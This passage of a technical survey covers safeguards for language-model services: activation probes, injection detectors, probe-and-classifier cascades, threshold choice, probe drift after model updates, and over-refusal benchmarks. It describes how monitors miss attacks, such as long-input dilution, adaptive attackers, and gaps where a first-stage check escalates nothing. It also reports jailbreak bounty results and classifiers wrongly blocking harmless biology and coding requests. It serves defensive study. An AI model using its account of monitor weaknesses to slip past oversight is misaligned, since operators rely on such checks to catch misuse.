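| Multi-turn | 63.3 | 35.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

Dilution explains the results on long attacks well. The mean probe missed nearly all of them and the attention probe missed most, although both did much better on short attacks. MultiMax missed almost none but flagged 7.8% of long benign inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1%. Rolling windows missed few long attacks and flagged few long benign inputs. They helped much less with multi-turn and rewritten attacks, where the harmful aim is hard to recognize.

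Training an attention probe on long inputs also works. The probe missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign inputs, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to build a system to load them. An ordinary attention probe may be enough for operators who receive mostly short inputs. It performed as well as the newer designs on public datasets without a large shift between training and test data.

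The researchers also automated part of the design work with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at MultiMax-like solutions without being given them. Its final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long benign inputs. The search used some long examples to compare candidates, so this isn't a pure test of how well a probe trained on short data works on long inputs.

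To rank the designs, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one weighted score that counts flags on ordinary traffic most heavily. AlphaEvolve's design scored 2.53%, the rolling-window probe 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. This comparison supports the claim that the best probes come close to the language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, but not the stronger claim, which the paper makes in places, that they outperform them. The scores match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the 5 that the paper gives. With a weight of 5, the gap widens, with the rolling-window probe scoring just over 4% and Flash about 3%.

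A cascade did better than either classifier alone. The probe passes requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the confidence intervals for most settings overlap. The exact saving is also uncertain. At the setting with the lowest error, the share of requests sent to Flash is 8% in the paper's main text but about 3% in an appendix. If those requests were of average length, the cost would be about one twelfth or one thirty-third of Flash's, so one fiftieth probably refers to a cheaper setting or to shorter requests.

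Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't say which design or threshold Google uses, or how the probes perform on live traffic. They also state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

### Before the answer or during it

A check on the prompt's last token, such as Attention Tracker, gives no result until the model has processed the whole prompt, which for a very long document is much of the computation.

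A probe that scores every token can update its result as the model reads. MultiMax needs to remember only the highest score so far for each head. For an attention probe, Kramár and colleagues derive a similar shortcut:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{\sum_{j \le n+1} e^{s_j}}$$

Here *A_n* is a head's weighted average after *n* tokens, *v* is the new token's score, and *β* is the new token's share of the total weight. If the average is 0.4 and a new token with a score of 2.4 has 10% of the total weight, the average becomes 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.0, or 0.6. The probe stores two numbers per head, regardless of input length.

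The MultiMax score never falls as the input gets longer, so a service could stop processing as soon as the score crosses the threshold. An average could later drop back below the threshold. Keeping a running score also suits agents, because when a tool returns a web page, the probe has to score only the new tokens.

The probe can continue the same calculation while the model writes its answer, but the user may see part of the answer before the probe flags anything. The operator would also need to train and test the probe on responses. Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs and didn't test whether a probe could interrupt an answer.

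### What a model update breaks

The numbers an internal check reads can change meaning whenever the model's weights change. Duan (2026) measured this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* by training linear probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applying them unchanged to updated versions. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of tests. Across all updates, probes that detect harmful prompts lost a median of 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

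The information usually remained in the activations after these updates. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the signal to a different direction.

AUROC can also stay the same while the threshold stops working. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If an update raises every score, benign and harmful, by one standard deviation, the ranking and AUROC don't change, but the same threshold now flags about 9% of benign prompts.

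Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found such shifts in public models. They set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1% and ran 18 tests on 16 updates. The rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when they moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

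An update can also make a check too lenient. Recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5% between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, again with almost no change in AUROC. That update removed a limit on how far back each token could attend, so it would probably have disturbed a check on attention weights too.

Most of the large increases came from turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one, which operators rarely do in a live service. Of the nine tests on later updates and training steps, six stayed within a factor of two. But the two groups also differed in data and input format, so the comparison doesn't show that later updates are safer.

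An operator can reset the threshold with little effort by running a stored set of benign prompts through the updated model and setting the threshold again from the new scores. In all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. However, the set must contain no harmful prompts. At a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000 can push it above every benign prompt's score. When this happened in the tests, recall fell below 2%.

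A new threshold doesn't restore lost recall. In the Mistral-7B example, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the threshold reset. Duan's repair instead runs unlabeled prompts through both versions of the model and learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In one set of tests, the map repaired all 111 damaged probes by a fairly lenient standard, under which a probe had to recover half its lost AUROC or reach 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried two forms of this repair, AUROC held up but the false-positive rate often missed its target, so the operator would still need to reset the threshold.

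Probes can also be built to depend less on one model version's activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests "anchored" probes, which describe an activation by its similarity to those of reference prompts. One form still performed well after Qwen2.5-7B received further refusal training. Another did better than standard probes on a 3-billion-parameter model but worse on the 7-billion-parameter version, so anchored probes also need testing after a model update.

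Neither Duan nor Shire and Kim tested selected attention heads, so we don't know how often a chosen set still works after a model update, and it is safest to repeat the selection. If the new model's vectors have a different length, the old probe can't run. Even if it can run, the operator should score stored benign and harmful prompts on the new version before release, because most of the failures that Shire and Kim found would not have shown up in AUROC alone.

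## Combining the levels

An operator who runs both checks needs a rule that turns two results into one decision. The system can block when either check flags a request, block only when both do, use one check to decide which requests the other examines, or combine the two scores into one.

### Four rules on the same requests

Suppose the whole-input screen has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the internal check has 90% and 10%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one check doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

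If the system blocks any input that either check flags, an attack gets through only when both checks miss it. That happens for 0.5% of attacks (0.05 × 0.10), so recall is 99.5%. A benign request gets an answer only when both checks pass it, which happens for 85.5% of benign requests (0.95 × 0.90). The system refuses the other 14.5%.

If both checks must flag an input before the system refuses it, the system stops 85.5% of attacks (0.95 × 0.90) and refuses 0.5% of benign requests (0.05 × 0.10).

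| Rule | Attacks stopped, of 1,000 | Benign requests refused, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 950 | 500 |
| Internal check alone | 900 | 1,000 |
| Block if either flags | 995 | 1,450 |
| Block only if both flag | 855 | 50 |
| Escalate the screen's flags to the internal check | 855 | 50 |

Escalation blocks the same requests as the "both" rule but uses less compute, because the internal check runs only on requests the screen has flagged. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the screen flags 5.9% of requests.

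Since a flag from the first-level screen no longer causes a refusal by itself, the operator can lower the screen's threshold. Suppose this raises its recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to 20%. The cascade then stops 89.1% of attacks and refuses 2% of benign requests, and the internal check examines about 21% of traffic.

A cascade can also have two thresholds, like the one Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini, and block the highest-scoring requests without running the second check. Suppose 600 of the screen's 950 correct detections and 20 of its 500 false alarms score above the upper threshold. The internal check receives the remaining 350 attacks and 480 benign requests. At its usual rates, it flags 315 of these attacks and 48 of these benign requests, so the whole system blocks 915 attacks and 68 benign requests.

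These rules discard information, because a request just over a threshold counts the same as one far above it. Combining the scores avoids this, usually by converting each probability *p* into a logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and taking a weighted average. The logit is zero at 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. Suppose one request scores 0.65 on both checks and another scores 0.9 on one and 0.2 on the other. With equal weights, their average logits are 0.62 and 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 on the average logit blocks the first request and passes the second. If each check instead had its own probability threshold of 0.7, the "either" rule would pass the first and block the second.

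The error rates alone don't determine how well a combined score works, but a simple model gives an idea. Assume that each check's scores follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for benign and harmful requests. The screen's rates then imply that its two averages are 3.29 standard deviations apart, and the internal check's averages are 2.56 apart. For independent scores, the best weighted sum has a separation of

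$$d = \sqrt{3.29^2 + 2.56^2} \approx 4.17$$

The table compares recall at the false-positive rates of the two simple rules.

| False-positive rate | Simple rule | Screen alone, threshold moved | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 99.5% (either) | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 85.5% (both) | 76.2% | 94.5% |

The third column is the fair baseline for any combination, since an operator can always change the false-positive rate by moving one threshold. Against this baseline, the "either" rule adds less than one percentage point of recall in this example. The combined score does best in both rows, but it requires both scores for every request and enough labeled examples to set the weights.

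### When both checks make the same mistakes

The two checks' false alarms are probably not independent. For example, a security engineer's CV that discusses prompt injection may raise both checks' scores for the same reason. If the internal check flags half of the screen's false alarms instead of a tenth, the "both" rule refuses 5% × 50%, or 2.5%, of benign requests. That is 250 of the 10,000, five times the earlier figure, even though each check is as accurate on its own as before.

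Half is a plausible figure for difficult traffic, since Yin and colleagues' head-output detector flagged about 58% of a set of hard benign prompts.

If two checks have error rates *a* and *b*, and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, they are both wrong on a share of requests equal to

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With rates of 5% and 10%, the square root is about 6.5%, so a correlation of only 0.31 raises the shared errors from 0.5% to 2.5%.

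The same formula applies to missed attacks, and the numbers in this example are the same because the checks miss 5% and 10% of attacks. At a correlation of 0.31, the "either" rule misses 2.5% of attacks, compared with 0.5% if the misses were independent. Each rule therefore depends on the checks making independent errors of the kind it is meant to reduce, which are false alarms for the "both" rule and misses for the "either" rule.

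Combining scores doesn't remove this problem. If the two scores in the normal model have a correlation of 0.5 within each class of requests, the best combined separation falls from 4.17 to 3.46, only slightly above the 3.29 of the screen alone. Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.5% drops from 94.5% to about 81%. A somewhat weaker second check can therefore add more than a stronger one if its mistakes overlap less with those of the first check.

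An operator can measure the overlap between the two checks by running both on the same labeled requests and counting the errors they share. The operator has to count errors on benign and harmful requests separately, because two checks can miss different attacks and still share most of their false alarms.

### What the first level lets through

A cascade can catch only the attacks that its first level blocks or escalates. If the first level lets through 50 of 1,000 attacks, the system's recall is 95% even with a perfect second level. The second level can still reduce false refusals.

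Lowering the first threshold helps only with attacks that score near it. The injection detectors that Biswas tested gave the attacks they missed scores close to zero, so escalating those attacks would mean escalating much of the benign traffic too. An operator can instead use a different first check or a second check that runs on every input.

Cascades sometimes outperform each of their components. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran a probe on every interaction and sent a fixed share, those the probe was least certain about, to a language model acting as a monitor. The combination did better than either method alone across a range of computing budgets. It did so even with some monitors weaker than the probe, such as a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, which suggests that the two methods used different information.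 The task was to recognize high-stakes conversations, not attacks, so people trying to avoid detection could produce a different pattern of errors.

When the second check is more accurate than the first on nearly every kind of request, a cascade mainly saves money. In *CT0* (2026), for example, the second check alone caught more jailbreaks than the cascade at a similar false-positive rate.

### Which check goes first

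Running the text screen first reduces the number of requests that need internal inspection. Requests that the screen blocks outright never reach the large model, and those it passes need no further check. This order suits an operator who has to run a stand-in model for the internal check, because the stand-in then processes only the suspicious requests that remain.

Screening the whole input first also suits checks that use attention weights, because reading those weights usually requires slower attention code. A service could send only the flagged requests to machines that run this code and leave the rest on faster ones.

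We know of no deployed system that screens the text first and then inspects attention weights, though one may exist, because developers publish few details of their safeguards. An operator who builds one has no public performance data from live traffic to compare with.

Running the internal check first makes sense when the guarded model has already computed the activations. Most requests are benign and the model will process them anyway, so computation is wasted only on prompts that the system later blocks. Even a linear probe that reads all 46 layers of a model needs about 1/21,000 of the computation of a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

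The first level of a cascade should use little compute, but it also has to cover every threat that the system is meant to stop. Neither Prompt Guard 2 nor Attention Tracker would escalate a plain request for dangerous information, so a system that ran either one first would miss most such requests, whatever came second. Checks for different threats should run side by side under the "either" rule. A cascade works better for two checks that detect the same threat but need different amounts of compute.

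### A probe and a text classifier at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2026) is the most detailed public account of a two-level system on real traffic. The system first runs an internal check, a linear probe on activations from all layers of the guarded model, and then a text classifier. The probe doesn't read attention weights, so the results support combining internal and external evidence but provide little evidence about attention-layer checks.

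The earlier system scored inputs and outputs separately, so it could miss attacks that looked harmless in the prompt alone and in the response alone. The researchers therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores the response together with the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time. This used about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers.

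They then tried a cascade made only of text classifiers. A small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier that needed roughly three times as much compute. The small model still accounted for most of the compute, because it needed a third as much for the same traffic but processed about ten times as much traffic. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model, which leaves less than a factor of two for the cascade.

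The probe reduces the first level's cost to almost nothing. For each token it multiplies the activations by learned weights to get a logit, *z*. During training, the researchers averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Averaging prevents a single high-scoring token from flagging the exchange, as with the rolling windows on Gemini. In use, the system computes an exponential moving average instead, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

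Training has a further difficulty. The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. An ordinary training loss would teach the probe to be suspicious of harmless openings. The researchers therefore weighted the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently found it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

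Here *y* is the label of the exchange and *ℓ* is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. Suppose the average logit is −2 in the opening of a harmful exchange and 2 in the harmful part. The opening gets about 2% of the weight and the harmful part 98%, so training hardly penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a benign exchange with the same two values, the false alarm gets 98% of the weight, so training lowers its logit.

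The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from paid attackers whose work had never been used for training. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and it did best with both. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and it did worse with fewer. The probe outperformed the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the larger one, which the researchers had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more benign scientific requests, a drawback for a system that guards against chemical and biological misuse.

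Averaging the probe's logit with the Haiku classifier's worked substantially better than using either alone, while averaging the two text classifiers gave only a modest gain. The researchers attribute the difference to the probe and the Haiku classifier ranking jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two text classifiers did. This fits the arithmetic above, but it covers only attacks, so it doesn't show that the probe and the Haiku classifier raise different false alarms on benign requests. The researchers also chose each pair's weights on the test set, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

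In the final system, the probe follows each exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generates its response. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A mildly opposing classifier score therefore can't outweigh the probe score. If the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −1, the total is 0.65. The classifier score would have to be below about −2.4 to make the total negative.

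The researchers evaluated this system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A shadow deployment normally scores real traffic without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A system that refused everything the probe escalated would refuse about 110 times as many exchanges.

The same limit on recovery applies to this cascade, because the Haiku classifier never scores an exchange if the probe's score stays below its threshold. But an attack that the probe misses in the prompt may still raise its score once the model begins to answer. A system that checks only inputs can't catch an attack at that stage.

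Failures of the second level matter because far more exchanges are escalated than refused. If the classifier stops responding, the service can either refuse all escalated exchanges, which make up 5.5% of traffic, or rely on the probe alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during their tests, so an operator should decide in advance what the system does when a component fails.

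### Reading the comparison of four systems

The paper compares the final system with its three predecessors. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table lists the number of these vulnerabilities found alongside the published rates.

| System | Computation, relative to the last generation | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
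|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage text cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The system saves a lot of computation because the compute-intensive classifier runs on only 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

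The production system refuses more traffic than the two-stage text cascade, at 0.050% compared with 0.036%, or 500 requests per million instead of 360. Differences in traffic may partly explain this, since the systems guarded different models at different times. Still, the table isn't evidence that adding a probe lowered false refusals.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and calls it an 87% drop from the original 2025 system. The paper defines the figure as the share of all queries refused, which would include any correct refusals. The 87% comes from comparing it with the 2025 system's 0.38 percentage points. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% that the researchers measured for their own version of that system.

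The vulnerability rates are the least certain column because they are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 findings. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts on the production system would produce 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage cascade's rate, they would produce 1.7 on average, with a nearly 50% chance of one or none. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which is only roughly true when people build on their earlier work. The results are consistent with the production system being the most robust of the four, but there are too few findings to establish this.

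Conditions also changed between campaigns. The guarded model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the previous generation, Opus 4 for the next two systems and Sonnet 4.5 for the final one. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the maximum reward to $35,000.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The one high-risk finding took 30 hours, and nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Nobody in the bounty program found such an attack on the two-stage cascade either. Experts outside the program later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the same could happen to the production system.

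### What current services do with a flag

A flag need not lead to a refusal. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers it if it concerns biology, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports.

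This fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user still gets a response, though from a different model. It also lets Anthropic accept more of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities and expected the classifiers to keep blocking some benign requests.

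In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two categories cover all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but fewer blocks aren't evidence of that, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks.

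OpenAI's cascades have first screened for topic rather than harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, in which a fast classifier determines whether content relates to biology and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the content the first one selects. A topic is easier to recognize than harmful intent, so such a filter can have high recall, but it also sends biology students' harmless questions to the second classifier.

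OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a more recent model, describes production classifiers as a layer on top of the model's own training. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A flag can affect a user's later requests as well as the current one, so a false alarm may have lasting effects. The card dates from September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

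Google acts on accounts as well as single requests. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that operate while the model runs and, separately, monitoring and account enforcement after launch. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, keeps real-time defenses against misuse, and only selected cyber defenders will have access at first.

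An operator can refuse requests that both checks flag and send those that only one flags to a less capable fallback model, which avoids choosing between the "either" and "both" rules. With the rates from the start of this section and independent errors, this system would refuse 50 of 10,000 benign requests and send 1,400 to the fallback. Of 1,000 attacks, it would refuse 855, send 140 to the fallback and miss 5. If the internal check repeats half of the screen's false alarms, the system would refuse 250 benign requests and send 1,000 to the fallback. The fallback model needs its own safeguards because it would receive the 140 attacks that one of the two checks missed.

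## Setting thresholds between false refusals and missed attacks

However an operator combines the checks, someone still has to choose a threshold, and the right choice depends on how rare harmful requests are.

### How rarity affects a good detector

The system from the previous section that blocks only when both checks flag a request has a recall of 85.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If it receives a million requests and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it stops 855 of the 1,000 attacks and refuses 4,995 of the 999,000 benign requests, so only about 15% of its refusals are correct. If 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it stops eight or nine of the ten attacks and still refuses about 5,000 benign requests, so only about one refusal in 600 is correct.

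In general, if a share *π* of requests is harmful, the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

$$\text{share of refusals that are correct} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the refusals to be correct at the same recall, the system could refuse only about 0.086% of benign requests when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. To meet the same target when 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it could refuse only about one benign request in 117,000.

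The rate also depends on whether the operator counts every attempted attack as harmful or only those that would succeed. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analyzed about 462,000 attempts to attack an email assistant in a public challenge. Only 0.72% achieved everything the attacker wanted. If 1 email in 1,000 contained an attempt like these, about seven in a million would contain a fully successful one.

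### Why F1 on a balanced test set picks the wrong threshold

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, F1 equals 2*r*/(1 + *r* + *f*), where *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. Suppose a low threshold gives a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%, while a high threshold gives 85% and 0.5%. Their F1 scores are 0.927 and 0.916, so an operator who maximizes F1 picks the low threshold. On a million requests with 1,000 attacks, the low threshold stops 100 more attacks than the high one but refuses about 95,000 more benign requests. With this more realistic mix, the high threshold has the better F1 score, 0.248 against 0.019.

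When Hashmi and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized F1 on validation data, their detector flagged 27.7% of NotInject, a set of 339 hard benign prompts. When they instead chose a threshold to limit false alarms on NotInject examples, a slightly different version of the detector flagged 2.1%. They recommend the F1 threshold only for picking out emails to review, and the one that limits false alarms for blocking an action or asking the user to confirm it.

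### Starting from real traffic

A better procedure starts with the false-refusal rate that users can tolerate. For someone who sends 20 requests a day, a rate of 0.5% means one false refusal every ten days, and 0.05% means one every hundred days. If several checks can each block a request, their combined false-refusal rate has to stay within this limit. Five checks with false-positive rates of 0.01% each can together refuse at most 0.05% of benign requests, whether or not their errors overlap.

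The operator then scores a sample of benign requests from the application's own traffic and sets the threshold so that the chosen share scores above it. A low target rate requires a large sample. With 10,000 requests and a target of 0.05%, only about five scores determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.10%. With 200,000 requests, the range narrows to about 0.04% to 0.06%. The sample must be free of real attacks, as when the operator resets a threshold after a model update.

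A threshold borrowed from another task can fail badly even when the detector ranks requests well. In *CT0*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) applied a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 to 165 injection attacks and 70 benign controls. The detector almost always scored attacks above controls (AUROC 0.998), but it caught only 21 of the attacks. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught 88. Neither threshold flagged any controls.

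The last step is to report recall at the chosen threshold for each type of attack, because an average can hide a type that the system almost never catches. At the strict threshold, Hashmi and colleagues' detector reached an F1 of 0.73 on BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, web pages and other content, but it caught only 2.3% of a set of attacks against tool-using agents from NVIDIA. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model prompted to act as a judge, caught 75% of the NVIDIA attacks with a similar false-positive rate on NotInject, so the strict threshold alone does not explain the detector's low recall.

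When recall at the tolerable false-alarm rate is too low, the detector needs to improve. Hashmi and colleagues first trained a detector without hard benign examples, and it wrongly flagged 65.2% of NotInject prompts. Adding some NotInject prompts to the training data cut this to 0.6% on the remaining ones, while F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. Some of the improvement may be specific to NotInject, because the training and test prompts came from the same small collection. In a separate test, a detector had only 36.9% recall on BIPIA once its threshold was high enough to cut NotInject false alarms to about 5%.

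### When the harm is worth more false refusals

A single tolerable rate may not suit every kind of harm. If a missed attack costs *C_M* and a false refusal costs *C_F*, the expected cost per request is

$$\pi (1-r)\, C_M + (1-\pi) f\, C_F$$

Suppose the operator can choose between a low threshold, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and a high one, with a recall of 85.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The table gives the total harm from errors over a million requests, counting one false refusal as one unit. The weights for a missed attack are only illustrative.

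| Harm | Share of requests | Cost of one missed attack | Total, low threshold | Total, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and common, such as insults | 1 in 100 | 5 | 52,000 | 12,200 |
| Severe and rare, such as help with a weapon | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 550,000 | 1,455,000 |

The high threshold is better for the mild harm and the low threshold for the severe one. Rarity alone doesn't justify a low threshold. For the rare harm, the low threshold stops about one more attack per million requests but wrongly refuses about 45,000 more people, so it is better only if one missed attack is worse than roughly 47,000 false refusals. Nobody can measure precisely how many false refusals are as bad as one missed attack, but an operator may be able to judge whether the number is clearly above or below 47,000.

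If the score is a calibrated probability of harm on real traffic, the best threshold for blocking is *C_F*/(*C_F* + *C_M*). That threshold is about 17% for the mild harm and one in a million for the severe one. Few classifiers are calibrated at such low probabilities, so in practice the operator has to compare thresholds on test data.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier rather than delay the model until the classifier was more precise. In a small, unreviewed test by seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 ordinary multiple-choice questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a later, stronger cybersecurity classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

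### One detector at two thresholds

CT0, which Mayoral-Vilches built for security work, shows how much a small change in threshold can matter. The model has about four billion parameters and can judge a request in two ways. Its fast mode produces a score in about 8 milliseconds without generating text, and its slow mode generates a verdict. In October 2026 he reported results on 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 210 benign prompts written to resemble them.

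| Setting | Attacks detected | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast score, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast score, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade, with the slow judge on about 34% of requests | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Slow judge on every request | 96.6% | 14.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 catches 132 more attacks and flags 20 more benign prompts. This looks like a good trade because the test has nearly ten attacks for every benign prompt. If the same rates held for a million requests containing 1,000 attacks, the change would catch 66 more attacks and flag about 95,000 more benign requests, or roughly 1,400 for each extra attack. Ordinary requests resemble attacks less than the test's benign prompts do, so the real number of false refusals would probably be lower.

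With only 210 benign prompts, the false-positive rates are also imprecise. The 6.7% rate is 14 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%. The other three settings flagged 30, 31 and 34 prompts, which are too close to rank. Even a detector that flagged none of the 210 could have a true rate above 1% on such prompts, so this test can't show that a system meets a target of 0.05%.

The cascade's rule probably explains most of its false alarms. It sends requests that score between 0.3 and 0.7 to the slow judge and applies a threshold of 0.2 to all others. A request that scores 0.25 is therefore flagged without review, while a more suspicious one that scores 0.5 is reviewed. The published rates imply that 20 of the cascade's 31 false alarms were benign prompts that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Sending this range to the judge as well would add about 150 requests, or 7% of the test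 set.

### Who gets wrongly refused

False refusals fall mostly on people whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so the average rate can be low even when one group's rate is high. If security staff send 1% of an application's requests, and the system wrongly refuses 5% of those requests and no others, the overall false-refusal rate is 0.05%. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found that two defenses refused less than 1% of ordinary science, math and coding questions but raised the refusal rate on prompts that resemble unsafe ones by 8 and 16 percentage points.

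Those prompts came from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test written by hand. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, plus 200 unsafe counterparts to catch models that answer everything. Some safe prompts use a word with two senses, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask how to gut a fish, how to build a weapon in Minecraft or what a dangerous term means. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including 24 of the 25 set in a safe context such as a game or a sport. A guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.8%).

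Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench* to get a much larger set. They had one language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept the rewrites that a majority of three other models judged safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include the hard subset, about 1,000 prompts that at least three large or recent models refused. The head-output detector flagged more than half of this subset.

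Some of the prompts labeled safe are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the filter would be harmful. The share in the hard subset could be higher, because models refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones. If they refused them ten times as often, selecting refused prompts would raise the harmful share from 1.8% to about 15%. An operator should therefore read some of the flagged prompts before counting them all as errors.

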